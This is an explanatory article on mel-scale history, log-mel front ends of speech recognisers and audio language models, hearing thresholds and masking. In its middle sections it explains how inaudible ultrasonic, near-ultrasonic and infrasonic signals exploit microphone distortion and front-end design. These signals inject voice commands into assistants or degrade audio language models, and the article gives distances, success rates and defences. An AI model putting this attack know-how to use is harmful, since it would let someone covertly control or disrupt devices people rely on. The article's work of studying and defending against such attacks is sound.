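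Stevens and Volkmann replaced the scale in 1940. Their listeners heard a low and a high tone and adjusted three tones between them until all four steps in pitch seemed equal. They did this for three overlapping ranges, which together covered 40 to 12,000 Hz. By definition, a 1,000 Hz tone at 40 dB above threshold has a pitch of 1,000 mels. As Greenwood points out, the 1940 scale did not use judgements of half pitch, and engineers' formulas approximate this version.

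In 1956 Stevens asked two students, one of them Greenwood, to check whether the order of listening mattered. Seven people divided the range from 400 to 7,000 Hz into four steps that sounded equal. All seven set the dividing tones higher when they listened upwards than when they listened downwards. Greenwood later found that the 1940 mel scale matched only the upward settings. Combining the two directions to offset their biases gave steps that matched equal distances along the cochlea, which the mel scale does not. Seven listeners are a small group, but the effect appeared in all of them, which is a good reason to doubt that the mel scale measures pitch without bias.

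Music gives another reason for doubt. Stevens said that the fifth from 2,048 to 3,072 Hz seems about seven times larger than the fifth from 64 to 96 Hz, which surprised musicians. But Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) used listeners' judgements to derive a scale that comes close to the musical one, on which the two fifths are equal.

Results also depend on what listeners are asked. Warren reports that in R. J. Siegel's 1965 repeat of the half-pitch experiment, listeners put half the pitch of a 5,100 Hz tone at 47% of its frequency, close to an octave below. The usual mel formula gives 26%. Warren considers the octave a plausible basis for such judgements, while Greenwood objects to half-pitch judgements altogether. In 1940 Stevens gave listeners a 40 Hz tone to stand for zero pitch, and their half-pitch settings then agreed with the equal-step results. This seems more like another task of dividing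 an interval than a measurement of half pitch.

### The mel formula and its filters

The usual formula appears in Douglas O'Shaughnessy's 1987 textbook on speech communication:

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

For f well below 700 Hz the formula is nearly linear, and well above it is nearly logarithmic. The constants make 1,000 Hz equal 1,000 mels. Between 100 and 200 Hz, the scale rises by

2595 × log₁₀(900 / 800) ≈ 133 mels

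whereas between 8,000 and 8,100 Hz it rises by

2595 × log₁₀(8,800 / 8,700) ≈ 13 mels

The same 100 Hz therefore spans about ten times as many mels at the low end of the range as at the high end. On the ERB scale, the two intervals span 2.5 and 0.11 steps, a ratio of 22, so the mel scale understates how much more finely the ear separates low frequencies.

The mel scale comes from listeners' judgments of pitch, and its formula contains no information about how loud each frequency sounds. McLoughlin and colleagues mistakenly write that it uses equal-loudness data.

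To place 80 filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, software divides the range of 2,840 mels into 81 equal steps of 35 mels and converts the dividing points back to hertz:

f = 700 × (10^(mel / 2595) − 1)

The 80 points between the two ends are the filters' centres. Their spacing grows from about 22 Hz at the bottom of the range to about 266 Hz at the top. Each filter is a triangle that rises from zero at the centre below to one at its own centre, then falls to zero at the centre above. Its equivalent rectangular bandwidth is the average of the spacings on either side of its centre, and can be compared directly with that of the ear's filters.

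| Centre frequency | Zwicker's critical band | ERB of the ear's filter | ERB of a mel filter (80 filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | about 100 Hz | 36 Hz | 25 Hz |
| 1,000 Hz | about 160 Hz | 133 Hz | 53 Hz |
| 4,000 Hz | about 700 Hz | 457 Hz | 146 Hz |

The front end is coarser than the ear at 100 Hz and considerably finer at 4,000 Hz, which is close to the opposite of what the mel scale is supposed to achieve. The mel filters look finer than the ear at every frequency, but a 25-millisecond frame with the usual fading at its ends already blurs each frequency over about 60 Hz, and no later filter can undo that.

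Adding filters does not improve resolution at low frequencies. A 400-sample frame gives one measurement every 40 Hz, so with 128 filters spaced by this formula, several of the lowest filters contain no measurement. Padding the frame with zeros can fill them, but only by interpolating between the existing measurements.

### From spectrum to log-mel spectrogram

The front end starts from the spectrum X[k] of one frame and squares each magnitude to get power. It then multiplies the power at each frequency by the height of each triangle there and adds up the products:

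E[m] = Σ H[m, k] × |X[k]|², summed over all k

Here H[m, k] is the height of triangle m at frequency k. For example, 1,000 Hz lies between the centres of filter 28 (about 973 Hz) and filter 29 (about 1,026 Hz), so about 48% of the power at that frequency goes to filter 28 and 52% to filter 29. The front end then takes the logarithm of each E[m], usually with a floor. Repeating this for every frame gives the log-mel spectrogram. In *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) follow these steps with 80 bands and then normalise the results.

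In their survey of attacks, Abdullah and colleagues print the mel formula with the magnitude of a spectral component where its frequency belongs. The mel step determines which frequencies share a band. The formula as printed would instead compress strong components and leave the frequency axis unchanged, so equally strong components at 100 and 5,000 Hz would receive the same value.

### Cepstral coefficients

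For decades most recognisers applied one further step, the discrete cosine transform. It describes the row of M log-mel values in a frame as a sum of cosine waves:

c[n] = Σ L[m] × cos(π n (m − ½) / M), summed over m = 1 … M

L[m] is the logarithm of E[m], and the coefficients c[0], c[1] and so on are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). c[0] reflects the overall level of the frame, c[1] reflects the balance between low and high frequencies, and later coefficients reflect increasingly fine variations in the spectrum. For four bands with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the coefficients are 10, 3.15, 0 and 0.22, so the first two describe the falling spectrum almost completely. Recognisers typically kept about 13 coefficients, and discarding the rest removed much of the fine structure of the speaker's voice.

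The method is usually credited to Steven Davis and Paul Mermelstein, who in 1980 compared speech features on one-syllable words in continuous sentences. Hermansky and Pavel trace the underlying idea to a 1974 report by Bridle and Brown and credit Davis and Mermelstein with the triangular filters. In 1995, Hermansky and Pavel described mel cepstral features as dominant in speech recognition.

The cosine transform suited the statistical models of that period. Neighbouring log-mel bands overlap, so they tend to rise and fall together, but many of those models treated each feature as independent to save computation. Cosine coefficients are much less correlated, so the assumption did less harm. Using fewer numbers per frame also meant fewer parameters to estimate from scarce data.

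Neural networks can handle correlated inputs, and their first layer can learn a cosine transform if one is useful, since the transform is just a set of weighted sums. Applying it beforehand adds no information, and information is lost if some coefficients are discarded. The transform also mixes all the frequencies together. In a log-mel spectrogram, as Vieting and colleagues note, neighbouring channels hold neighbouring frequencies, so convolutional layers can detect local patterns such as a peak moving upwards. A common training method called SpecAugment hides blocks of adjacent channels to stop the network from depending too heavily on any one frequency range. Hiding a block of adjacent cosine coefficients would not hide a particular frequency range.

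### Triangular and gammatone filters

Triangles are easy to compute but do not resemble the filters that Patterson's method reveals. The gammatone filter is closer. Its response to a click is a tone that swells and dies away:

g(t) = t³ × e^(−2πbt) × cos(2πft)

Here t is the time since the click, f is the centre frequency and b is a constant close to the ear's ERB at that frequency. The gammatone filter's frequency response has a rounded top and long skirts. The filter passes about 96% of the power a tenth of an ERB from the centre, about 42% at half an ERB and about 7% at a full ERB. A triangular filter with the same ERB passes 90%, 50% and nothing at those distances. The gammatone filter's long skirts mean that a strong sound can leak into a neighbouring band, as it does in the ear.

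The two types of filter also differ in timing. All triangular filters work on the same 25-millisecond frame. Gammatone filters run directly on the waveform, and their response to a click takes about 13 milliseconds to peak at 100 Hz but 1 millisecond at 4,000 Hz. Neither type copies how the ear's response changes with level. Moore reports that the ear's filters are fairly symmetric at moderate levels, but that their low-frequency side becomes shallower at high levels. The lopsided curves in perceptual linear prediction imitate this asymmetry with fixed slopes of 10 dB per Bark towards low frequencies and 25 dB per Bark towards high ones.

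Large networks may not need a precise filter shape. *MelT* (Camargo, 2026) removed the triangular filters and measured each frame only at the mel-spaced centre frequencies. This makes all the bands equally wide and misses much of the energy between high-frequency centres. Without retraining, Whisper recognisers of medium size and larger still had word error rates statistically equivalent to those with their normal front end.

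### What current models receive

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, takes audio at 16,000 samples per second and computes 80 log-mel values every 10 milliseconds, each set from a 25-millisecond frame. The large-v3 version, released in 2023, uses 128 values. Similar settings remain common among recognisers and audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text or speech.

*Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser built on such a model, with 128 filter-bank values per frame. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026), which adapts the same recogniser, confirms that these are log-mel values with Whisper's frame length and interval. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the parent model, whose audio encoder also takes filter-bank features as input. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives 128 log-mel values for LFM2-Audio. *VISAI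 OpenSpeech* and *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) still use the older number of 80, and the FBK system reuses the encoder of Meta's SeamlessM4T v2.

The models differ more in how far they then shorten the sequence:

| Model | Input | Steps per second in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 128 log-mel bands | 50 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 128 log-mel bands | 12.5 |
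| LFM2-Audio | 128 log-mel bands | 12.5 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 encoder | 80 log-mel bands | 50 |
| VISAI OpenSpeech | 80 log-mel bands | 12.5 |
| Moonshine v2 | waveform | 50 |

Spectrogram settings last partly because trained encoders are reused. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that starting from a trained encoder worked far better than training one from scratch, and that several teams built on Whisper's. A reused encoder needs the same kind of spectrogram it was trained on, so a choice made for Whisper in 2022 can determine the input of a model in 2026.

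Developers also choose mel features for engineering reasons. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes a model that generates speech from 80 log-mel bands, using longer frames of 50 milliseconds. It uses these bands instead of learned features because they are interpretable, work with many methods of rebuilding a waveform and avoid the artefacts of learned compression. Its claim of "minimal information loss" is too strong, since log-mel features discard phase.

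Some language models receive audio as discrete tokens, which are entries from a learned codebook, but these tokens can still be computed from the output of mel filters. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a network turns a log-mel spectrogram into 25 vectors per second. A quantiser then represents each vector by 20 tokens, and each token after the first encodes part of the error left by the earlier ones. After further merging, the language model receives 6.25 vectors per second. The tokeniser in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a speech synthesiser, also begins with 128 mel bands, in what the paper calls a "Whisper-style" front end. In both systems, any detail that the mel filters merge is lost before the tokens are computed.

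*Moonshine v2* (Kudlur, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser that uses no mel filters. It cuts the waveform into separate 5-millisecond pieces of 80 samples and normalises each piece. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is almost linear for small values and grows logarithmically for large ones. Two convolutional layers learn to extract features from the result and reduce the sequence to about 50 steps per second. The largest version averages a word error rate of 6.65% on eight English test sets, so good recognition does not require a mel filter bank. But Kudlur and colleagues describe many of these choices as informed guesses, and they did not train the same network on log-mel features for comparison.

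## The audible range, the recorded band and signals outside hearing

The mel filters of most recognisers run from 0 to 8,000 Hz, while textbooks give the range of human hearing as 20 Hz to 20 kHz. The difference has little effect on ordinary transcription. But sounds outside human hearing can affect a recogniser, and researchers have used them to give silent commands to voice assistants and to disrupt audio language models.

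### The threshold in quiet

Hearing does not stop abruptly at 20 Hz or 20 kHz. Towards either end of the range, a tone has to be more and more intense before anyone notices it. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a listener hears a tone of a given frequency when nothing else sounds. A common formula, usually credited to the acoustician Ernst Terhardt, approximates it for a young person with good hearing:

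T(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

Here f is the frequency in kilohertz and T is the threshold in dB SPL. The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it by up to 6.5 dB around 3.3 kHz, and the third raises it steeply at high frequencies. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) uses this threshold as the lower limit of a masking model.

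| Frequency | Threshold from the formula |
|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 83 dB |
| 100 Hz | 23 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB |
| 3,300 Hz | −5 dB |
| 8,000 Hz | 5 dB |
| 16,000 Hz | 66 dB |
| 20,000 Hz | 160 dB |

A negative value means that the listener can hear a tone weaker than the 0 dB reference. Between 16 and 20 kHz, only a third of an octave, the threshold rises by 94 dB to a level that would injure the ear. Solving the formula for frequency shows which tones are audible at a given level:

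| Level of the tone | Lowest audible frequency | Highest audible frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB SPL | about 120 Hz | about 11,800 Hz |
| 60 dB SPL | about 30 Hz | about 15,600 Hz |
| 80 dB SPL | about 21 Hz | about 16,800 Hz |

So the conventional range applies to fairly intense tones and people with good hearing. The formula is also only a fitted curve, and it is inaccurate at very low frequencies. It gives a threshold of 83 dB at 20 Hz, while ISO's equal-loudness standard puts it near 78 dB. At 10 Hz the formula gives 145 dB, but listeners in laboratories detect tones at roughly 100 dB. People can therefore hear below 20 Hz if the sound is intense enough.

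Age mostly affects the upper end of the audible range. *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that sensitivity between 16 and 22 kHz declines with age-related hearing loss. Researchers who study inaudible commands disagree about where hearing stops. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) rejected sounds between 18 and 20 kHz because children can still hear them. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) treated everything above 16 kHz as inaudible. That is reasonable for many adults, but a young listener might well hear a 16 kHz tone at 70 dB.

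### Sampling and the 8 kHz limit

Digital recording has a much sharper upper frequency limit than the ear. At 16,000 samples per second the limit is 8,000 Hz, and higher frequencies cause errors if they reach the sampling stage. A 10,000 Hz tone sampled at that rate gives the same numbers as a 6,000 Hz tone. It completes 0.625 of a cycle between samples, which looks the same in the samples as 0.375 of a cycle in the opposite direction. Engineers prevent this error, called aliasing, with a low-pass filter before sampling.

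Most devices record a wider band than the recogniser uses. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes a typical microphone with a filter that cuts off near 20 kHz and a converter that takes 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second. Software can then filter the recording again and reduce the rate to 16,000.

The share of the audible range that the 8,000 Hz limit removes depends on the scale. In hertz, the recording keeps 40% of the range from 20 Hz to 20 kHz. In octaves, it keeps about 8.6 of the 10, because 8 to 20 kHz spans only 1.3 octaves. On the ERB scale, which measures frequency in units of the ear's filter bandwidths, it keeps about 80%.

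### Telephone speech and speech above 8 kHz

Traditional telephone lines carry roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, about 3.5 octaves. Wideband telephony carries 50 to 7,000 Hz. The speech intelligibility index, a 1997 US standard, weights each frequency band by how much it contributes to understanding average speech. The traditional telephone band has about 78% of the total weight, and the wideband range has about 98%.

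In quiet surroundings, people follow nearly every sentence on an ordinary telephone because context makes up for much of what is missing, so these weights are not percentages of words understood. Unfamiliar names and single syllables are harder to make out. Callers spell out their surnames because much of the hiss that separates *s* from *f* lies above 3,400 Hz.

A recogniser also loses part of its input when the speech comes from a telephone call. Converting the call to 16,000 samples per second does not restore the missing frequencies. Of 80 filters spaced evenly on the mel scale from 0 to 8,000 Hz, 11 have their centres below 300 Hz and 24 above 3,400 Hz, so 35 filters receive little or no speech. A network trained only on full-band recordings then receives a spectrogram that is nearly blank at the top and bottom.

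Speech contains energy above 8 kHz, mostly in *s* and similar consonants, and more of it in the voices of women and children. This energy makes a voice sound more natural, helps listeners judge where a talker is, and can help a little when several people are talking. But the intelligibility index gives it almost no weight, and Song and Mittal observe that many recognisers keep only the spectrum below 8 kHz.

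### Difference frequencies in a microphone

With a filter near 20 kHz and another at 8 kHz, ultrasound should never reach a recogniser. The weak point is the order of the parts. Sound first moves the microphone's diaphragm, an amplifier then strengthens the resulting voltage, and only after that does the low-pass filter remove high frequencies. A perfect microphone would multiply the incoming sound s by a constant. A real one adds a small distortion, which is approximately proportional to the square of the sound:

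output = A · s + B · s²

B is much smaller than A. If s is the sum of two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂, squaring it produces tones at 2f₁, 2f₂, f₁ + f₂ and f₂ − f₁. In Song and Mittal's example, tones of 25 and 30 kHz produce a difference frequency of 5 kHz. The filter then removes every tone except this one, including the original two, so the recording contains a 5 kHz tone that was not in the air.

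Speech is a sum of many tones. If the differences between the frequencies in an ultrasonic signal match the frequencies in a spoken command, the distortion leaves a rough copy of the command in the recording. To test how close the copy was, Zhang and colleagues compared the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of the word "Hey" with those of two recordings of it. The distortion score was 3.1 when a phone recorded the word played aloud and 7.6 when the word arrived by ultrasound. Scores below 8 are usually low enough for speech recognition.

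Unlike the mismatches in loudness and frequency resolution, this one arises before the signal reaches the front end. The recording already contains a voice by then, so features modelled more closely on the ear would not remove the mismatch. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that success depended more on a device's audio hardware than on its recognition software.

The squaring also limits the attack, because when the ultrasound reaching the microphone is 10 dB weaker, the copy of the command is 20 dB weaker and soon disappears into the noise. The attack therefore needs intense ultrasound, and ultrasound loses intensity quickly with distance.

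### Commands by ultrasound in 2017

DolphinAttack tested seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car. The tests took place in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise, and a command counted as successful only if the system got every word right. For the wake-word tests, the system had to respond to a phrase such as "Hey Siri" without anyone touching the device. The table gives the greatest distances for some of the devices.

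| Device | Command recognised | Wake word recognised |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not applicable |
| Nexus 5X | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

Noise reduced the success rate, especially for longer phrases. On an Apple Watch, "turn on airplane mode" worked every time with simulated office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The wake word still worked 90% of the time with street noise. Siri's check on the speaker's voice gave partial protection, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices activated a phone trained on a different voice.

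Song and Mittal worked in a closed meeting room and repeated one command 50 times on each of two devices. An Android phone 3 metres away carried it out all 50 times, and an Amazon Echo 2 metres away did so 40 times. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone. When they raised the loudspeaker's power by a factor of about 2.6, the range of both devices grew by a factor of 1.6. This is close to the square root of 2.6, as expected if sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance. Doubling the range would therefore take about four times the power, and more at long distances, where the air absorbs much of the ultrasound.

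The distances depend on the attacker's equipment as much as on the device. In Song and Mittal's demonstration, a command sent from 2 metres away opened the camera on a Nexus 5X, whereas the DolphinAttack team could not get the same model to respond beyond 11 centimetres. The table shows what one set-up achieved, so a device with a short distance is not necessarily safe.

Ultrasonic attacks on Siri and Alexa are black-box in the usual sense, because they did not require the assistants' internal parameters, although the DolphinAttack team did assume that an attacker could study the same model of phone or speaker in advance. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) classes ultrasonic attacks as white-box.

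### Longer distances and ordinary loudspeakers

Loudspeakers distort sound too. If an attacker raises the power to reach farther, the loudspeaker starts to produce the difference frequencies, and people nearby can hear them. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) write in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that the 3-metre attack of the previous year was already partly audible for this reason.

Roy and colleagues' system divided the signal among many small loudspeakers so that each one leaked less audible sound. The total leak stayed 5 to 10 dB below the threshold in quiet, which they used as their test of silence. An Amazon Echo responded to the wake word half the time at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The attack worked on Siri from up to 27 feet and on a Samsung phone from up to 30. It also worked from outside a house through open windows, but not with the doors and windows closed. Roy and colleagues could not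 say whether more power would get the signal through, or whether such intense ultrasound would cause audible distortion in the human ear as well.

All of this work used special loudspeakers. Xia and colleagues avoided them by using near-ultrasound, between 16 and 22 kHz, which many ordinary loudspeakers can play. A command hidden in a video or an app could then come from the victim's own equipment. Of 17 devices, 16 responded to commands from another device's loudspeaker and 10 to commands from their own.

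The practical limits were similar to those of 2017. When one device attacked another in quiet conditions, the wake word and the command both worked every time. In café-level noise, the wake word worked 80% of the time and the command 40%. MP3 compression discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, and MP3 files never worked against the Siri devices. They did work against the devices running Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana, whose wake words need less bandwidth.

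The iPhone 6 Plus was again the only device that resisted. Xia and colleagues compared its microphone with that of an iPhone X by playing both an 18 kHz tone at rising levels. The older phone's output stayed proportional to the sound up to a level about 40 dB higher, which they attribute to an amplifier with low gain. This protection also made the phone less responsive to quiet speech. When they played an ordinary "Hey Siri" softly from 50 centimetres away, the iPhone 6 Plus activated 10% of the time and the iPhone X every time.

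### Defences

The most direct defence is to stop ultrasound before it reaches the part that distorts it. A microphone could be made less sensitive above 20 kHz, or a filter could remove ultrasound before the amplifier. DolphinAttack also proposes a circuit that detects an ultrasonic command and subtracts the copy that distortion adds to the recording. Roy and colleagues point out that a second microphone for ultrasound could detect an attack. All of these defences require new hardware, so they don't protect devices already in people's homes.

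Software can look for traces of the distortion instead. DolphinAttack describes a classifier that was trained on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them made by ultrasound, and sorted the remaining 14 correctly. This shows that the two kinds of recording can differ, but 14 samples of one phrase, all spoken by synthetic voices, give very little information about the error rate in normal use.

Roy and colleagues based their detector on the mathematics of the distortion, which squares the ultrasonic signal. Squaring produces a copy of the command, v, and a weaker term, v². Part of the v² term falls below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy, and this part rises and falls with the voice. The detector measures the power below 50 Hz and how closely that power follows the voice's fundamental frequency. It also checks whether the waveform is skewed towards positive values, as it should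 be when a squared term is present.

Roy and colleagues tested their detector on 12 hours of recordings, including attempts to hide the low-frequency traces of attacks with added noise. About 97% of the detector's alarms were real attacks, and it caught 98% of the attacks. Covering a trace with noise raises the power in a band that should be nearly empty, which is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that every attack must leave such a trace. The method also works only for voice commands, so it would miss other uses of ultrasound, such as jamming a microphone.

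Another way to detect an attack relies on air absorbing ultrasound faster than it absorbs a voice. An ultrasonic command should therefore vary more in strength between a smart speaker's microphones than a voice does. Roy and colleagues at first found this difference a good sign of an attack, but they then managed to defeat the method. It also cannot work on a device with a single microphone.

Xia and colleagues argue that carefully designed near-ultrasound can evade several earlier software detectors. Their own defence checks the recording for the near-ultrasonic signal, which the microphone must have picked up if the attack worked. It made no errors, but they tested it only in simulation because they had no access to the software of commercial assistants. It would have to run before the audio is reduced to 16,000 samples per second, because that step removes the near-ultrasonic signal.

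Liu and colleagues distinguish defences that only detect an attack from complete defences, which also disable it. For a voice assistant, the difference may be small if the device ignores any command that raises an alarm. The user would then have to repeat a sentence after a false alarm.

### Ultrasonic commands in 2025 and 2026

The weakness persists in devices newer than those of 2017. *SUAD* (2025) reports activation rates above 89.8% on six smartphones, using ultrasound that travels through solid material instead of air, which removes the need for a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that inaudible near-ultrasonic speech still reached speech-driven language models through ordinary loudspeakers and microphones.

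Hardware protection has made less progress. *MetaGuardian* (2025) accepts that a filter before the amplifier reduces the effect, but notes that changing commercial microphones and attaching external filters are both difficult in practice. *SUAD* proposes a complete defence that needs no new microphone. The device plays its own ultrasonic signal, which mixes with the attacker's inside the microphone and disrupts the command. The defence blocked more than 98% of attacks without affecting normal speech.

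The physical principle therefore still applies, as do the need for intense sound and the effect of background noise. The distances and success rates from 2017 come from particular phones and speakers, and are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. It is also no longer safe to assume that an attacker must bring special equipment into the room.

### Infrasound and audio language models

Sound below 20 Hz, called infrasound, can enter a recording without the help of distortion, because sampling sets an upper limit on frequency but no lower one. Many mel filter banks also begin at 0 Hz. In a bank of 80 filters, the lowest covers roughly 0 to 45 Hz. A 25-millisecond frame contains at most half a cycle of an infrasonic wave, so the wave's energy also spreads into the next few bands.

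*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether infrasound could make audio language models fail. The researchers, a different group from the DolphinAttack team, were not trying to give the models commands. They designed one waveform using a single model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and added it unchanged to recordings for six models. Four had open weights, and the other two were GPT-audio-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. The models had to answer questions about audio, recognise emotions, transcribe speech and translate it.

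Step-Audio 2 Mini had the largest loss, 67 percentage points. It recognised the emotion in 75% of clean recordings but in only 8% of those with infrasound. The emotion collection has eight categories, so guessing would score about 12.5%, and the model had lost essentially all its ability to recognise emotion. Other losses on this task were smaller, partly because the models already scored low on clean recordings. GPT-audio-mini, for example, scored only 9%. On questions about speech, sounds and music, each of the six models lost between 11 and 15 points.

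Random noise of the same overall strength did similar damage on several of these tests. Step-Audio 2 Mini fell to 12% on emotions with random noise, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 61.3% on the audio questions with either kind of interference. Across 18 combinations of model and question type, Zhang and colleagues found that infrasound lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points more than random noise, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, infrasound had the strongest effect on translation for all six models.

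The samples were small, with 100 recordings per test and 300 for the combined audio questions. A score near 50% on 100 recordings has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The fall from 75% to 8% is far too large to be chance, but small differences between models or between attacks could be due to chance.

Ordinary noise is about as harmful, so the importance of the result depends on whether people can hear the infrasound. In a listening test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise was from 1 to 7. The average was 1.33 for recordings with infrasound and 1.17 for clean ones, while the least noticeable of the other attacks scored 3.75. However, the students listened through consumer headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce infrasound poorly, so the ratings may have been low partly because little of it reached their ears. In a real attack, a source powerful enough to disturb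 the microphone would also expose everyone in the room to the infrasound directly.

The researchers also found that no more than 0.08% of the added energy leaked into the audible band, which puts the leak about 31 dB below the whole added signal. Whether the leak is audible depends on its absolute level and frequency. If the infrasound reached a listener at 100 dB SPL, the leak would be at about 69 dB. By the threshold formula, this would be inaudible at 20 Hz but clearly audible at 40 Hz, where the threshold is about 48 dB.

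It is unknown how intense the sound would have to be. Zhang and colleagues simulated what the microphone receives by adding the waveform to the recording instead of playing infrasound through the air. They therefore showed that models are vulnerable to such a signal once it is in the recording, but did not test how easily an attacker could put it there. They cite other experiments in which small microphones picked up sound below 20 Hz, but phone microphones weakened it considerably and some devices filter it out. They also warn that an ordinary phone or laptop loudspeaker may not be able to produce it at the required level.

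The defence compares the spectrum of each recording with typical clean and disturbed spectra. If the recording looks disturbed, the system asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely on what is intelligible and consistent across them. When the second recording was clean, mean accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. The gain was smaller when the interference continued.

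Asking again can lower accuracy when the recording is clean. Forcing a second request for every clean recording hardly changed most scores, but it reduced Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the audio questions from 75% to 62%. The detector was also less precise on the emotion recordings, where about a fifth of its alarms were false.

A simpler defence would be to remove everything below about 50 Hz, since speech has almost no energy there. Zhang and colleagues tested direct suppression of low frequencies, but it recovered less accuracy than a clean second recording did. This is surprising, because a filter should remove added infrasound almost completely. The infrasound might have leaked into higher frequencies or caused clipping, which occurs when a waveform exceeds the largest value a recording can hold. A later filter could not repair the damage clipping would do to the speech.

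## Masking and its use in feature extraction

The threshold in quiet applies only when no other sound is present, which is rare outside a laboratory. Another sound, called the masker, can make the first harder or impossible to hear. In *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics*, Balazs, Holighaus and colleagues (2016) define the amount of masking as the difference between a listener's thresholds with and without the masker. If someone can hear a tone at 3 dB SPL in silence but needs 28 dB SPL when a louder tone is playing, the louder tone causes 25 dB of masking.

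In simultaneous masking, the masker and the sound it hides overlap in time. In forward masking, the masker hides a sound that follows it, and in backward masking, it hides a sound that came just before. Music compression has used masking for decades, but the standard front end of a speech recogniser has no step that imitates it.

### The upward spread of masking

Low sounds mask high ones more easily than the reverse. Allen, in *Nonlinear Cochlear Signal Processing and Masking in Speech Perception*, credits the first description of this asymmetry to Mayer, who worked with clocks, organ pipes and tuning forks. Fletcher published the first measurements with tones in 1923. Wegel and Lane extended them a year later, with Fletcher as their listener.

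Wegel and Lane played a 400 Hz tone at increasing levels and recorded how strong a second tone had to be before Fletcher could hear it. At 450 Hz, masking began when the 400 Hz tone was only about 16 dB above its own threshold, and grew by 1 dB per decibel added to the masker. At 3,000 Hz, masking began only when the 400 Hz tone was about 60 dB above threshold, but then grew by 2.4 dB per decibel. Masking of tones below 400 Hz grew by less than 1 dB per decibel. At high levels, the 400 Hz tone could mask a 1,000 Hz tone more than it masked a 450 Hz tone.

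The cochlea's layout helps to explain the asymmetry. A tone produces a travelling wave that starts at the end of the cochlea that responds to high frequencies and dies away soon after reaching the place that responds to the tone's own frequency. A low tone therefore disturbs the places for higher frequencies on its way, while a high tone barely reaches the places for lower ones.

Two tones close in frequency produce beats, a regular rise and fall in loudness that can reveal a tone the listener could not otherwise hear. Egan and Hake reduced this problem by using a narrow band of noise around 410 Hz as the masker. Moore reports that masking in such experiments falls by 55 to 240 dB per octave below the masker's frequency, and much more gradually above it. In Egan and Hake's results, raising the noise from 70 to 80 dB raised the threshold for hearing a tone by about 10 dB near 410 Hz, but by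 more than 10 dB between 1,300 and 2,000 Hz.

### Tones and noise as maskers

Noise masks a tone much better than a tone masks noise. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) gives an example of each. A band of noise at 80 dB SPL, one critical band wide and centred on 410 Hz, just masked a 410 Hz tone at 76 dB, 4 dB below the noise. A 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB just masked a similar band of noise at 56 dB, 24 dB below the tone.

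Other experiments broadly agree. According to Painter and Spanias, the difference is usually between −5 and 5 dB when noise masks a tone, and between 21 and 28 dB when a tone masks noise. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, a tutorial review, gives about 6 and 20 dB. This is probably because a pure tone has a steady level, so a listener can notice the fluctuations that even weak noise causes, whereas a tone added to noise hardly changes the fluctuations already there. Painter and Spanias also cite Hall, who attributed the asymmetry to the relative bandwidths of the two sounds rather than to anything special about tones.

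### Forward and backward masking

Experimenters measure forward masking by playing a masker, stopping it and presenting a very short sound after a variable delay. Moore reports that the masking, in decibels, falls in proportion to the logarithm of the delay and disappears after 100 to 200 milliseconds, however strong it was at first. Painter and Spanias give a wider range, 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the masker's strength and duration. Masking increases with the masker's duration, at least up to about 50 milliseconds.

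Forward masking also grows slowly with the masker's level. A masker 10 dB stronger may raise the threshold of the following sound by only 3 dB. Compression in the cochlea may explain this. Allen describes measurements by Rhode in which the basilar membrane's movement grew by only 1 dB for every 4 dB increase in sound level near its most sensitive frequency. At that rate, a masker 10 dB stronger increases the response by 2.5 dB, so a faint following sound, which undergoes little compression, needs to be only about 2.5 dB stronger to be heard.

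The cause of forward masking is less clear. The membrane may still be vibrating, nerve cells may respond less after strong stimulation, or activity and inhibition may persist in the brain. Allen suspects that the outer hair cells cause it but acknowledges that this is controversial.

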